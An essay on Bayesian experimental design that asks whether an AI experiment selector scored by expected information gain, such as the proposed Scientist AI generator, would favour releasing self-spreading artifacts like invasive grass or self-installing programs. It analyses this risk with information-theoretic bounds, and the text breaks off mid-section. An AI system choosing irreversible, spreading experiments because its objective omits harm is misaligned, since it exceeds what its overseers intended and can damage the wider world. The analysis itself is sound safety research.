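# Diminishing Returns from More Observations in Information-Seeking Experiment Selection

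## How an information-seeking selector works and why spreading artifacts might attract it

Bayesian experimental design is the branch of statistics that treats choosing an experiment as a decision under uncertainty. A researcher lists the competing answers to a question, assigns each a probability, and works out what each candidate experiment would probably show if each answer were true. The researcher then scores the experiments, usually by how much information each is expected to provide, and runs the one with the best score. AI researchers have proposed giving this job to software, which can score far more candidates than a person could think up.

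Some experiments release things that can multiply, such as plants that set seed, questionnaires that include a request to pass them on, and programs that install themselves on other machines. Each copy is one more thing to observe, so software that picks experiments by the information they are expected to yield might favor those that spread, even though nobody asked it to spread anything. The standard answer is that it won't, because there is only so much to learn about any one question and a modest experiment usually reveals most of it. That is correct for a great many questions, but there are exceptions, and the answer depends on assumptions about the software that are easy to miss.

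### Uncertainty in bits

Suppose a seed company has bred a new grass and wants to know whether it survives drought better than the old variety. The *hypothesis set* is the list of rival answers that an experiment is meant to distinguish, here yes and no. The *prior* is the probabilities the company gives those answers before it sees any data, and the *posterior* is the probabilities it gives them afterwards. If the company has no reason to lean either way, it starts at one half for each.

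*Entropy* turns such a set of probabilities into a single number for how uncertain the company is. For answers with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the formula is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

and the unit is the bit. An evenly balanced yes/no question has exactly 1 bit of entropy. Four equally likely answers have 2 bits, a yes/no question on which the company is already 90% sure has 0.47, and a settled question has none.

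Suppose the company now plants a test plot whose result is correct 80% of the time, whichever answer is true. A good result raises the company's confidence in the new grass from 50% to 80%, and a bad one lowers it to 20%. Either way, entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.72, so the plot provides 0.28 bits of information.

If the company starts out 90% sure that the new grass is better, a bad result lowers its confidence to 69% and raises entropy from 0.47 bits to 0.89. The company has learned something but is less certain than before. However, it should expect a bad result only 26% of the time, and a good result cuts entropy to 0.18. Averaged over both results, the plot leaves 0.36 bits of uncertainty, a fall of about 0.10. The same plot reduces uncertainty by less than half as much when the company already thinks it knows the answer.

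This average is the measure that the British statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956, in *On a Measure of Information Provided by an Experiment*. The *expected information gain* of an experiment is the average fall in entropy over the hypotheses that the researcher predicts it will bring. For an experiment d with possible results y,

EIG(d) = H(prior) − Σ p(y | d) × H(posterior after y),

where the sum runs over all the results and p(y | d) is the probability of seeing y if the researcher runs d. A second form gives the same number without any posteriors:

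EIG(d) = the average of log₂ [ p(y | h, d) / p(y | d) ],

where h is a hypothesis drawn from the prior and y is a result drawn as if h were true. The ratio compares how well that one hypothesis predicted the result with how well the whole hypothesis set predicted it. In the evenly balanced case a plot reads correctly four times in five, with a ratio of 0.8/0.5 and a logarithm of 0.68. The fifth time the ratio is 0.2/0.5 and the logarithm is −1.32. The average comes to 0.28 bits again.

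Lindley's measure is a forecast that the researcher makes before the experiment, using their own probabilities. It does not include money, time or damage, and it gives a bit of information about lawn grass the same weight as a bit about a cancer drug. A designer who cares about these things has to add them to the score or handle them separately.

### The experiment generator proposed for the Scientist AI

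A *selector* is the part of a system that scores candidate experiments and picks one or more. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) contains one of the fuller descriptions of a selector in the AI safety literature. The paper proposes a "Scientist AI", which is trained to explain what it observes and to answer questions with probabilities, whereas an agent acts in the world to reach goals. The selector is the paper's answer to the objection that science needs experiments and that choosing them looks like the work of an agent.

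In the Scientist AI proposal, research is a cycle. The Scientist AI holds a posterior over theories that explain the data so far. A separate network, the experiment generator, proposes experiments that would help distinguish those theories. People run or simulate the experiments, the results are added to the data, and the cycle repeats. The Scientist AI also screens the proposed experiments for danger.

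Nobody could list every possible experiment and compute Lindley's measure for each, so the scoring has to be learned. The first step is to train an estimator, a neural network that takes a description of an experiment and estimates its information gain. Its training examples come entirely from simulation. An exploratory version of the generator draws a candidate experiment, say twenty plots in a dry valley. The Scientist AI draws a theory relevant to that experiment from its posterior, then draws an outcome as if the theory were true and the experiment had been done. The same model supplies the two probabilities in Lindley's ratio, and the logarithm of that ratio is the estimator's training target. For a single grass plot, each target would be either 0.68 or −1.32, and a network fitted to their average would predict about 0.28.

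The estimator lets the generator train without working through large numbers of theories and outcomes for every candidate experiment. Bengio and colleagues would train the generator as a GFlowNet, a type of network that learns to draw varied samples, with higher-scoring ones drawn more often. The score here is estimated information gain, so the generator samples a range of experiments, favoring those with higher estimates, rather than searching for the single best one.

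The generator's training never rewards it for what happens in the world after an experiment. If it proposed something that spreads, the cause would be the way experiments are scored, not a hidden aim. Bengio and colleagues foresee one way experiment design could go wrong: the AI might tamper with the sources of its information gain. They propose excluding such hacking from the experiment's scope and modeling the AI's own computations as outside the hypothetical world. This remedy may not cover a grass that seeds itself across a county, because the extra plants would provide real data without any tampering.

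The 2025 generator is still a proposal, and the design now described by researchers at LawZero, the Montreal non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded to build the Scientist AI, leaves experiments out. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) consider two theories that fit all past observations equally well. Their system would average across both theories rather than look for a new experiment to separate them. They write that it has no drive to resolve uncertainty by intervening in the world, and no channel through which a user could give it one. This seems to rule out the 2025 generator, whose whole job is to find such experiments. The two might still be compatible if the generator sits outside the Scientist AI proper and people run the experiments.

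But then the generator is also outside the safety argument. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make a formal safety case for one component, the Predictor, which estimates probabilities. Any agency the system needs goes into a scaffold, the code that queries the Predictor and acts on its answers, and they leave the safety of agentic scaffolds to future work. Lu and Bengio (2026) divide the system the same way in *AI Safety*. The scaffold takes the goal, makes the plan and proposes actions, and the Predictor checks them. An experiment selector would most naturally be part of the scaffold.

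In 2026, Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that a non-agentic guardrail for other AI systems would come first, followed by an agentic Scientist AI built on the same principles. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the core components. LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a Canadian article from November 2026. LawZero still expects the system to contribute to scientific breakthroughs, so something that chooses experiments may well come back into the plan. Whatever LawZero's timetable, the puzzle about spreading arises for any software that ranks experiments by Lindley's measure.

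### The worry as an argument

A *spreading artifact* is anything released as part of an experiment that makes or causes further copies of itself. The case for expecting a selector to pick one goes like this:

1. Adding observations to an experiment never lowers its expected information gain.
2. Each copy of a spreading artifact is a further source of observations.
3. So a design whose artifact spreads scores at least as high as the same design with an artifact that stays put.
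4. The selector favours higher scores, and its score contains nothing that counts against copies.
5. So the selector leans towards designs that spread.

Under Lindley's measure, extra observations never lower the score. The expected gain from two readings equals the expected gain from one plus what the other is expected to add, which is never below zero. At worst, the company can ignore the extra reading. With two plots instead of one, the expected gain on the evenly balanced question rises from 0.28 bits to 0.46. This figure applies if the plots are *conditionally independent observations*, meaning that their readings are unrelated once the true hypothesis is fixed. If the same freak storm hit both plots, their readings would not be conditionally independent, and the second would add less.

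The claim that copies are further observations is less exact, since a plant adds no data if nobody measures it. Spreading can even remove data. If the new plant seeds itself into the comparison plots, where the old variety was supposed to grow alone, the company loses its comparison. The experiment is then worse than the original and its score can drop, so some spreading designs will score badly. This doesn't reassure me much, because a good selector would pass over those designs and find others whose copies are easy to count and don't interfere with the comparison.

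A bigger gap is that a score "at least as high" may not be higher. If copies leave the score unchanged, the spreading design ties with the contained one, and the selector has no reason to prefer either. The worry holds only if copies raise the score enough to change what the selector picks.

The trouble, if that happens, is that the company can dig up twenty plots when the trial ends but cannot remove a grass that has reached every roadside in the region. Fornasiere and colleagues grant that scientifically illuminating experiments can be harmful, but Lindley's measure has no term for harm.

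### The reply as an argument

The reply goes after that gap:

1. Expected information gain cannot exceed the entropy of the hypothesis set. This limit is the *ceiling*.
2. For most questions, a contained experiment of ordinary size already comes close to the ceiling.
3. So copies can add only the small remainder.
4. A remainder that small does not change what the selector picks.
5. So the selector does not lean towards designs that spread, except on questions where every contained experiment of ordinary size stays far below the ceiling.

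In the grass example, the company's question has 1 bit of uncertainty. One plot provides 0.28 bits, so all other possible measurements combined, including those from a continent covered in the new grass, can add at most 0.72 bits. A few dozen more plots would provide nearly all of that, and the company can plant them behind a fence.

Twenty plots would be less useful for other questions about the same grass. Suppose the company wants to know whether one plant in a million turns poisonous to cattle. Twenty plots would almost certainly contain no such plant even if the answer were yes, so the company would finish about as uncertain as it began. If it asked how the grass does in each of the region's ten thousand pastures, it would be asking ten thousand questions, and the limit on how much it could learn would be correspondingly higher. If it asked how fast the grass moves from field to field,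 it would learn little from plants that stay where it put them. Rare events, whole populations and spread itself are the usual exceptions to the reply. How much they matter depends on how often a selector meets such questions and on whether a contained experiment could answer them just as well.

The ceiling is the only one of the reply's premises that is a theorem. The claim that ordinary experiments come close to it is empirical, and depends on how informative each observation is and how much the observations repeat one another. It also assumes a short list of rival hypotheses. For a selector used to study how an entire ecosystem works, the hypothesis set is so large that no experiment, however large, gets near the ceiling, so the bound still holds but is not useful.

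Whether a small remainder changes anything depends on the selection rule. A rule that always picks the highest-scoring design will pick the spreading design even if it leads by only a thousandth of a bit. A generator that samples, like the one in the 2025 proposal, would pick two designs with nearly equal scores about equally often. This is better, but the spreading design would still have a fair chance of being picked.

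All of this concerns the true expected gain from one experiment on one question. The selector in the 2025 proposal acts on a neural network's estimate of that gain, and a theorem about the true gain does not bound a mistaken estimate. A selector in use would also choose many experiments in sequence, so even a small chance of picking a spreading design each time could add up.

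## Why no experiment can teach more than the uncertainty already present

The ceiling follows from Lindley's definition alone, so it holds whatever an experiment releases and however far that spreads. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023), a review of the field, still uses the same definition:

expected gain = H(prior) − average H(posterior)

Entropy is a sum of terms of the form −p log₂ p. A probability lies between 0 and 1, and the logarithm of such a number is never positive, so no term in the sum is negative. The entropy of any posterior is therefore at least zero, and so is the average over all the posteriors an experiment might produce. Subtracting that average from the prior's entropy cannot leave more than the prior's entropy:

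expected gain ≤ H(prior)

An experiment reaches this limit only if every result it could produce would settle the question completely.

| Hypothesis set | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| 2 equally likely answers | 1 bit |
| 8 equally likely answers | 3 bits |
| 1,000 equally likely answers | about 10 bits |
| Yes or no, with yes at 1% | 0.08 bits |

The ceiling is log₂ n bits when n answers are equally likely, and lower for any other prior over those answers. Doubling the number of equally likely answers therefore raises the ceiling by one bit, and reaching 20 bits takes about a million answers.

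The last row is so low because the company already thinks it knows the answer. Suppose it puts the chance that the new grass harms bees at 1%. A perfect test would remove all doubt, but 99 times in 100 it would only confirm what the company believed.

If the test did find harm, 0.08 bits would seem a poor measure of what the company had learned. In *Changes in Utility as Information*, DeGroot measures a single result by comparing the best decision after it with the decision the company would have made without it, using the expected utility of each under the posterior. If the decision is to state probabilities and the utility is logarithmic, the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. By this measure, finding harm is worth 6.6 bits and an all-clear 0.014, and the average is again 0.08. A single result can be worth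 far more than the ceiling, but the value the company expects before the test cannot exceed it.

Other payoffs also limit how much an experiment can help. In one of DeGroot's examples, the payoff depends only on guessing the right answer. The company would guess right 99% of the time without a test, so even a perfect experiment could improve its accuracy by only one percentage point.

### The limit set by the record

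There is a second limit, which depends on what the researcher writes down. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, a set of lecture notes, shows that expected gain stays the same if the hypotheses and the data swap places in the formula:

expected gain = H(record) − average H(record, once the true hypothesis is known)

For a single grass plot, a good and a bad reading are equally likely beforehand, so the record has 1 bit of entropy. If the company knew the true answer, it would still not know whether this plot was one of the 20% that mislead, which leaves 0.72 bits. The difference is 0.28 bits, the same figure as before.

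The second term cannot be negative here either, so the gain is at most the entropy of the record, which is at most the number of binary digits in the record. A 1,000-byte readout has 8,000 binary digits, so it carries at most 8,000 bits of information, however many plants it describes.

The lower of the two limits caps how much an experiment can teach. For the company's yes/no question, the ceiling is 1 bit, so the size of the readout hardly matters. With 10,000 independent yes/no questions, one for each pasture in the region and each with equally likely answers, the ceiling would be 10,000 bits, and the 1,000-byte (8,000-bit) readout would be the lower limit.

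Copies that nobody observes add no information about which hypothesis is true. This follows from the data processing inequality, which Tulsiani proves. The true hypothesis influences what happens in the field, and what happens in the field determines the record. The second step can lose information about the hypothesis but cannot add any. A plant on a distant roadside can therefore contribute only by changing something the company records, for instance by shading a plant in a measured plot.

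Repetition adds no information either. If a thousand machines run the same calculation and all return the same number, the record is a thousand times longer but has the same entropy as one answer.

Even when the readings differ, most of the detail may be irrelevant. If all the plots are equally reliable and their readings are conditionally independent, the company learns as much from the number of good plots as from the full list of which plots were good. Twenty plots can give 21 counts, so the count contains at most 4.4 bits. For a million plots, the count would contain at most 20 bits.

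A record with high entropy is not necessarily informative. The readings from twenty plots together have about 15 bits of entropy, but at most 1 of those bits is information about whether the grass survives drought. The rest is noise from the plots themselves. A selector scored on the entropy of its data, rather than on its gain about the hypotheses, would get credit for all 15 bits, and each additional plot would raise its score by adding more noise.

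Choosing the most uncertain observations is a mistake, though Krause and Guestrin (2012), in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, describe it as common practice. For temperature sensors in a building, this rule often puts them at the edges of the area, where part of their range is wasted. The ceiling therefore applies to a selector's score only if the score counts information about the hypothesis set and excludes everything else the model is unsure of.

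### Why a sequence of experiments shares one ceiling

Splitting an experiment into many smaller ones doesn't raise the limit. With two grass plots, average entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.72 after the first and to 0.54 after the second. When the company adds the two gains, the 0.72 cancels out, leaving a total of 1 − 0.54 = 0.46 bits.

The same cancellation works for any number of experiments. If Hₜ is the average entropy left after t of them, the expected gains from T experiments add up to

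(H₀ − H₁) + (H₁ − H₂) + … + (Hₜ₌T₋₁ − Hₜ₌T) = H₀ − Hₜ₌T

When the expected information gains are added, the intermediate entropies cancel, leaving the company's starting entropy, H₀, minus the final entropy. The final entropy is at least zero, so the total gain is at most H₀. Expected information gain is also called mutual information, and this way of adding it up is called the chain rule for mutual information.

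A researcher who sees the first result before designing the second experiment will usually learn faster than one who fixes the whole series in advance. Foster, Ivanova and colleagues (2021) prove in *Deep Adaptive Design* that the sum also holds for these adaptive sequences. The total expected gain of a policy, a rule that picks each experiment based on the results so far, is the expected fall in entropy from the prior to the final posterior. A better policy gets closer to the ceiling with the same number of experiments but cannot raise it.

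Foster and colleagues use the result to train a neural network that plans ahead. Choosing whatever looks best at each step can be a poor strategy, as they show with the task of cutting a line into three equal parts with two cuts. Looking only one step ahead leads to a first cut in the middle, after which no second cut can give equal parts. *Policy-Based Bayesian Experimental Design for Non-Differentiable Implicit Models* (2022) derives the same sum directly from the chain rule. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) also uses the sum, so that a design policy accounts for the long-term effects of its choices.

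As long as the question and its true answer stay the same, two years of measurements together cannot provide more than 1 bit, even if the selector plans ahead. A selector that plans ahead could still favor a grass that seeds itself this year, because there would be more plants to measure next year. The extra plants could help the company learn the full bit sooner, or learn it when it otherwise would not.

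DeGroot proves that expected gains add up for every measure in his family. He corrects the claim, which he attributes to Lindley among others, that they do so only for the entropy-based measure.

The gains from actual results need not add up in the same way. Suppose a good reading raises the company's confidence from 50% to 80%, and a bad one then lowers it back to 50%. Measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the first step gains 0.28 bits and the second 0.32, for a total of 0.60, although the company is back where it began. If the same two steps happened again, the total would reach 1.2 bits, even though the uncertainty in the question can't exceed 1 bit.

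In *Planning to Be Surprised*, Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011) simulated 1,000 draws from a source with three possible outcomes and tracked how much information a learner gained about the outcomes' probabilities. The sum of the step-by-step gains kept rising, while the gain measured from the original prior fluctuated, and the difference between the two could be large. They conclude that such gains are additive only in expectation. A designer who wants to know how much uncertainty remains should therefore look at the entropy of the current posterior, because adding up past gains can give the wrong answer.

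### Quantities on a continuous scale

The proof of the ceiling assumed a list of separate possible answers. Suppose the company instead wants to know the germination rate, the share of seeds that sprout, which can be any number between 0 and 1. The usual extension of entropy to such quantities replaces the sum with an integral, and Krause and Guestrin point out that the result, differential entropy, can be negative.

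If the rate is equally likely to be anywhere in an interval of width w, its differential entropy is log₂ w, which is 0 for the whole range from 0 to 1 and −6.6 for an interval of width 0.01. An experiment that narrowed the rate from the first interval to the second would gain 6.6 bits, even though the starting entropy was 0. The proof fails here because it assumes the remaining entropy is at least zero.

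The gain is still well defined, but it has no finite upper limit. If the company wrote the rate as a percentage, from 0 to 100, both entropies would rise by 6.6 bits and the difference between them, which is the gain, would not change. *Expected information gain estimation via density approximations* (Li, Baptista and Marzouk, 2024) lists this invariance among the measure's useful properties.

Sun and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely at the start. The expected information gain from tossing it grows with the logarithm of the number of tosses and never levels off. The same is true of testing whether seeds sprout. A hundred seeds would provide about 2.7 bits about the germination rate, ten thousand about 6.0, and a million about 9.4. If a selector is scored on the exact rate, more seeds would always increase the expected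 gain.

To get a ceiling, the company has to decide how precisely it needs the answer. If it divides the range into 100 steps of 0.01 and asks only which step contains the rate, it has 100 possible answers and a ceiling of 6.6 bits. Steps of 0.001 would raise the ceiling to about 10 bits, and every further decimal place would add another 3.3. (An infinitely long list of separate answers can also lack a finite ceiling, even without a continuous scale.)

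The right resolution depends on what the answer is for. If the company only needs to print a rate on the packet to the nearest percentage point, steps of 0.01 are enough. But the hypothesis set used for scoring has to consist of those steps. If the software still scores information about the exact rate, testing a million seeds will score over 3 bits higher than testing ten thousand, and the extra bits will describe decimal places the company doesn't need.

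The size of the record still limits what an experiment can teach about a continuous quantity, since a 1,000-byte readout can carry at most 8,000 bits. But this limit is of little help when only 6.6 bits of the answer are useful.

### A bounded total does not imply shrinking steps

The ceiling limits how much the observations can add in total. It does not imply that each further observation adds less than the one before, because a later observation can add more than an earlier one without the total exceeding the ceiling.

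Krause and Guestrin give a counterexample to diminishing returns with two fair coins, where the question is whether they landed on different sides. Looking at one coin provides 0 bits of information, because the other is still equally likely to match it or not. Looking at the second coin then provides 1 bit, which answers the question.

The same thing can happen with any number of observations. Suppose that each of twenty plants independently has an equal chance of carrying or not carrying a certain gene, and the company wants to know whether the number of carriers is odd. A trial that tested only nineteen plants would score zero, because the answer would still depend entirely on the one left out. Testing that plant too would raise the score to the maximum of one bit. On a question like this, it would make sense for a selector to keep adding plants until all twenty were included.

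Few real questions behave this way. Krause and Guestrin prove that an observation never becomes more valuable as others accumulate if the observations are conditionally independent given the hypothesis. The twenty tests do not meet this condition, because someone who knew whether the number of carriers was odd could work out the last result from the other nineteen.

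## How quickly further observations lose value

Mathematicians call this property *submodularity*. Adding something to a small collection is worth at least as much as adding the same thing to a larger collection that contains the small one. Krause and Guestrin get the result for conditionally independent observations by writing the value of the next reading as a difference:

gain from the next reading = H(next reading, given the readings so far) − H(next reading, given the true hypothesis)

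The expected information gain from the next reading is how hard that reading is to predict, minus the reading's own noise. The noise doesn't depend on how many readings came before, but on average the difficulty of prediction can only fall as the company sees more data.

The company's first grass plot adds 0.28 bits, as before. The second will match the first 68% of the time, so its result is slightly predictable and has 0.90 bits of entropy. Subtracting the 0.72 bits that are noise shows that the second plot adds 0.18 bits. The third adds 0.13 and the fourth 0.10. Ten plots together provide 0.93 bits, and twenty provide 0.994.

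The readings also have to be equally informative for each one to add no more than the one before. For example, a reliable plot planted after an unreliable one can easily add more information than the first did.

If the readings are alike and conditionally independent, the ten-thousandth can add at most a ten-thousandth of the ceiling, because each of the 9,999 before it added at least as much. For a yes/no question, that is 0.0001 bits. But a spreading artifact makes many more copies, and going from 10,000 readings to 20,000 could still add about a quarter of a bit if every reading were very weak. To know whether copies matter, the company has to know how fast the gains fall, which depends on the question.

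### When there are only a few possible answers

Suppose a seed company has a sack that has lost its label. The sack holds one of two strains, which the company considers equally likely. One strain grows to 20 cm on average and the other to 22 cm. Within each strain, heights are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 cm, so the two averages are one standard deviation apart.

The company grows n plants and names the strain whose average height is closer to the plants' average. It makes a mistake if the plants' average falls on the wrong side of 21 cm. This average has a standard deviation of 2/√n cm, so 21 cm is √n/2 standard deviations from the true value, and the chance of a mistake is the area under the normal curve beyond that point. The expected gain comes from averaging the posterior entropy over all the heights the company might measure.

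| Plants measured | Chance of naming the wrong strain | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 0.16 bits |
| 4 | 16% | 0.49 bits |
| 10 | 5.7% | 0.79 bits |
| 20 | 1.3% | 0.95 bits |
| 30 | 0.3% | 0.99 bits |
| 100 | 3 in 10 million | 0.999999 bits |

The *plateau* is the range of experiment sizes over which expected gain is close to its ceiling. Here it begins at 20 or 30 plants. After 100 plants, observing any number of additional plants could add only about a millionth of a bit.

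Kang and Sompolinsky, in *Mutual Information of Population Codes and Distance Measures in Probability Space*, derive the general law. If the list of hypotheses is finite and the observations are conditionally independent, the remaining uncertainty eventually falls exponentially. The rate is the Chernoff distance between the hypotheses' predictions. For two hypotheses that give a result x the probabilities P(x) and Q(x), the distance per observation is

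D = −ln [ the smallest value of Σ P(x)^α Q(x)^(1−α), for α between 0 and 1 ]

The sum measures how much the two sets of predictions overlap. For a grass plot that reads correctly 80% of the time, the smallest value occurs at α = ½ and is √(0.8 × 0.2) + √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.8. Each further plot therefore eventually leaves about 80% of the uncertainty that was there before it. For the two strains D is 1/8, so each plant leaves about 88%, and the uncertainty halves roughly every five or six plants. (Kang and Sompolinsky also find a factor of 1/√n, which makes the fall slightly faster.)

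After 100 plants the company will nearly always be sure which strain it has, but in rare cases the sample average will be near 21 cm, where the data are about equally likely under either strain. Kang and Sompolinsky show that these cases account for most of the average remaining uncertainty. They also account for most wrong guesses, so the chance of a mistake falls at the same exponential rate as the uncertainty. No decision rule can make it fall faster, according to *Chernoff information of exponential families* (2011).

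With more than two hypotheses, the pair that is hardest to tell apart determines how quickly further observations lose value. *The Asymptotic Behaviour of Information Leakage Metrics* (2024) gives the same rule for an adversary trying to work out a secret from repeated observations. If the sack could hold any of five strains and two of them were nearly the same height, the company would soon rule out the other three and spend the rest of the trial telling those two apart.

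Exponential decay can still be slow when the strains differ only slightly, because the number of plants needed grows with the inverse square of the difference between their averages. If the averages were a tenth of a standard deviation apart, the company would need 2,000 plants to get 0.95 bits. At a hundredth of a standard deviation, it would need 200,000. It could probably grow that many grass plants behind a fence, but not that many oak trees. So an ordinary contained experiment may not come close to the ceiling even for a simple comparison of averages. The same is true for questions about rare events, where the gain stays near zero for much longer.

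Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding*, estimated how many neurons it takes to reach the plateau. They used recordings from mice looking at one of 32 equally likely striped patterns, so the neurons could provide at most 5 bits about which pattern was shown. Sixty-three neurons were enough to halve the uncertainty, and 613 of the 8,991 recorded came within 1% of the maximum. For 32 natural images, the figures were 71 and 513. Neurons in the hippocampus were less informative about the mouse's position on a track. It took 174 to halve the uncertainty, and all 1,485 together did not come within 1% of the maximum.

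In every case the remaining uncertainty fell exponentially. Kang and Sompolinsky's theory predicts this for conditionally independent neurons, and Li and colleagues assumed such independence when they calculated what the whole population would convey from separate fits to each neuron. The number of neurons needed is more informative. It is probably most reliable for the striped patterns, where the independence assumption reproduced the observed correlations well. The assumption did not reproduce strong correlations between cells in recordings from a salamander's retina.

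### When the answer is a number on a continuous scale

Now suppose the company has a new strain and wants to know its average height as precisely as possible. The heights of individual plants still have a standard deviation of 2 cm. Before the company measures any plants, its uncertainty about the average is also a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 cm.

In this case the prior counts for as much as one plant. After n plants the company has the equivalent of n + 1, and its uncertainty about the average has shrunk from 2 cm to 2/√(n + 1) cm. The entropy of a normal distribution falls by one bit each time its standard deviation halves, so

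expected gain = ½ log₂(n + 1)

This gives half a bit for one plant, 3.3 bits for 100, 6.6 for 10,000 and 15 for a billion. The nth plant adds about 0.72/n bits. Returns diminish here too, but far more slowly than for the sack of seed. The 101st plant adds 0.007 bits about the average height but would add less than a millionth of a bit about which of two strains was in the sack.

Clarke and Barron (1990), in *Information-theoretic asymptotics of Bayes methods*, give the general formula. They compare the true distribution of the data with the predictions of a Bayesian who knows the form of the model but not the values of its d parameters. With n observations the gap between them, measured as relative entropy (another name for Kullback–Leibler divergence), approaches

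(d/2) log n + c

where c does not depend on n. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *E-Values, Bayes Risk, Dual Role of Markov's Inequality*, describe the logarithmic term as the price of not knowing the parameter. Averaged over the prior, this gap is the expected information gain, a link that *Mutual Information, Metric Entropy, and Risk in Estimation of Probability Distributions* (1996) makes explicit.

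The germination rate is a single parameter, so a hundred times as many seeds should add about 3.3 bits, as in the earlier example. If the company wanted to estimate five separate quantities from each plant, the same increase would add about 17 bits. Clarke and Barron assume that the observations are independent and come from a source that does not change. Lattimore and Hutter (2014), in *Asymptotics of Continuous Bayes for Non-i.i.d. Sources*, obtain a comparable result without either assumption. The number of parameters must still be fixed, and models without a fixed number can keep gaining information faster than this.

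Logarithmic growth in expected gain is usually reassuring, because each extra bit per parameter takes four times as many plants. It is less reassuring when the plants reproduce. If a grass doubles its numbers every year and the company measures all of it, the expected gain rises by about half a bit per parameter every year for as long as the doubling continues. For the sack of seed, seven doublings from a single plant would reveal almost everything there was to learn.

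Information gain usually still grows logarithmically when each experiment is chosen more carefully. Paninski (2005), in *Asymptotic Theory of Information-Theoretic Experimental Design*, compares experiments picked one at a time for their expected gain with experiments picked at random. For models whose predictions vary smoothly with the unknown quantity, the remaining variance after n experiments falls in proportion to 1/n under both methods, so the total gain grows with the logarithm of n. The adaptive method generally needs fewer trials to reach the same precision.

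Paninski's exception is a noiseless threshold. Suppose every seedling dies above a certain salt level and survives below it. A researcher who tests one seedling at a time, always in the middle of the remaining range, halves the range with every test. Each test gives one bit of information, and ten tests narrow the range to 1/1,024 of its original width. A researcher who had to plant all the seedlings at once would need 1,023 to do the same. Kujala (2016), in *Asymptotic optimality of myopic information-based strategies for Bayesian adaptive estimation*, proves that the gain per trial tends to zero when the possible values form a compact set, such as an interval that includes its endpoints, and the predictions vary smoothly enough across it. A noiseless threshold violates the smoothness condition. Real seedlings vary, so the gain from testing them would eventually fall to the slower rate.

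### Copies that share an error

So far, we have assumed that each plant's error is unrelated to every other plant's. This is unlikely to hold for copies, because plants from one parent share its genes, and sensors from one factory may share a fault.

Suppose that each height measurement is the true average plus an error common to all the plants plus an error specific to that plant. If the common part accounts for a fraction ρ of the error variance, the correlation between any two plants' errors is ρ. Averaging cancels the individual errors but leaves the common one. The n plants are then worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones, the *effective sample size*:

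effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.01, endless copies are worth 100 independent plants.

| Plants measured | Expected gain, independent errors | Expected gain, correlation 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3 bits | 2.8 bits |
| 10,000 | 6.6 bits | 3.3 bits |
| 1 billion | 15 bits | 3.3 bits |

If the plants' errors have a correlation of 0.01, no number of plants can provide more than the 3.3 bits that 100 plants with independent errors would. Going from ten thousand plants to a billion then adds 0.007 bits, compared with 8.3 if the errors are independent. A correlation that small would be hard to notice in a trial of twenty plants.

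*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) derived such limits for sources whose errors are jointly normal, and called the upper bounds "remarkably low". *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gives an idea of how low, using AI judges, which are language models that grade text or choose between answers. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. With the same correlation, five judges would be worth nearly 2, and an unlimited number would be worth 2.6.

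Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation, 0.21, among ten judges made by prompting each of five models in two ways. Those ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three models that were more accurate and came from different companies had a correlation of 0.56 and were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. In *RoPoLL* (2026), the average correlations in a pool of thirteen judges were 0.49 on two datasets and 0.71 on a third, which implies that no number of similar judges would be equivalent to more than 2.0 independent judges on the first two datasets or 1.4 on the third.

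Effective sample size describes the variance of an average, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote. Still, it helps explain why they gained so much from adding a different sort of judge. Six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges. Adding five weaker models, whose mistakes were largely unrelated to those of the leading ones, doubled this to 3.8. By the formula, five more leading models with the same correlations would have added about 0.15.

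A shared error only does this damage if it looks like the effect the researcher is trying to measure. If good weather makes the new grass and the old variety equally taller, the company can compare the two and the weather cancels out. If the error makes only the new grass taller, no number of plants will separate it from a real difference. Neuroscientists draw the same distinction. *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* describes shared noise that moves a population of neurons in the same direction as a change in the stimulus. If the neurons would carry an amount of information I₀ without this noise, they carry I₀/(1 + εI₀) with it, which never exceeds 1/ε however many neurons there are. (The measure is Fisher information, which reflects how precisely the neurons can locate the stimulus and isn't counted in bits.)

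*Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* reports recordings of hundreds of neurons at once in awake mice, in which correlated noise reduced the neurons' information about the direction of a moving pattern. This is a reason to treat Li and colleagues' figures for independent neurons with some caution.

Shared errors also affect yes/no questions. With a correlation of 0.1, any number of plants from the unlabeled sack would be worth at most ten independent ones. The company would never gain more than 0.79 bits, and its chance of naming the wrong strain would never fall below 5.7%. The gain can therefore level off well below the ceiling, at which point more plants would not help but a genetic test might.

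Whether this makes spreading less attractive depends on where the error comes from. An error inherited from the parent plant affects every copy, wherever it grows. But if the error comes from the soil of one field, copies that escaped to other soils would provide information that another thousand plants in the same field could not. A selector comparing only those two designs would have a good reason to prefer the one that spreads. The company could get the same benefit from small fenced plots on several farms, if the selector had that option. The selector would also need a model that included the shared error. If it assumed the errors were independent, it would estimate that a billion copies provide 15 bits when they could provide only 3.3.

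### Observations that are worth more together

Dependence can also work in the other direction. Suppose the company runs a blind trial of the new grass against the old variety. A coin toss assigns one to plot A and the other to plot B, and only a sealed envelope records the assignment. Assume for simplicity that the better grass always wins.

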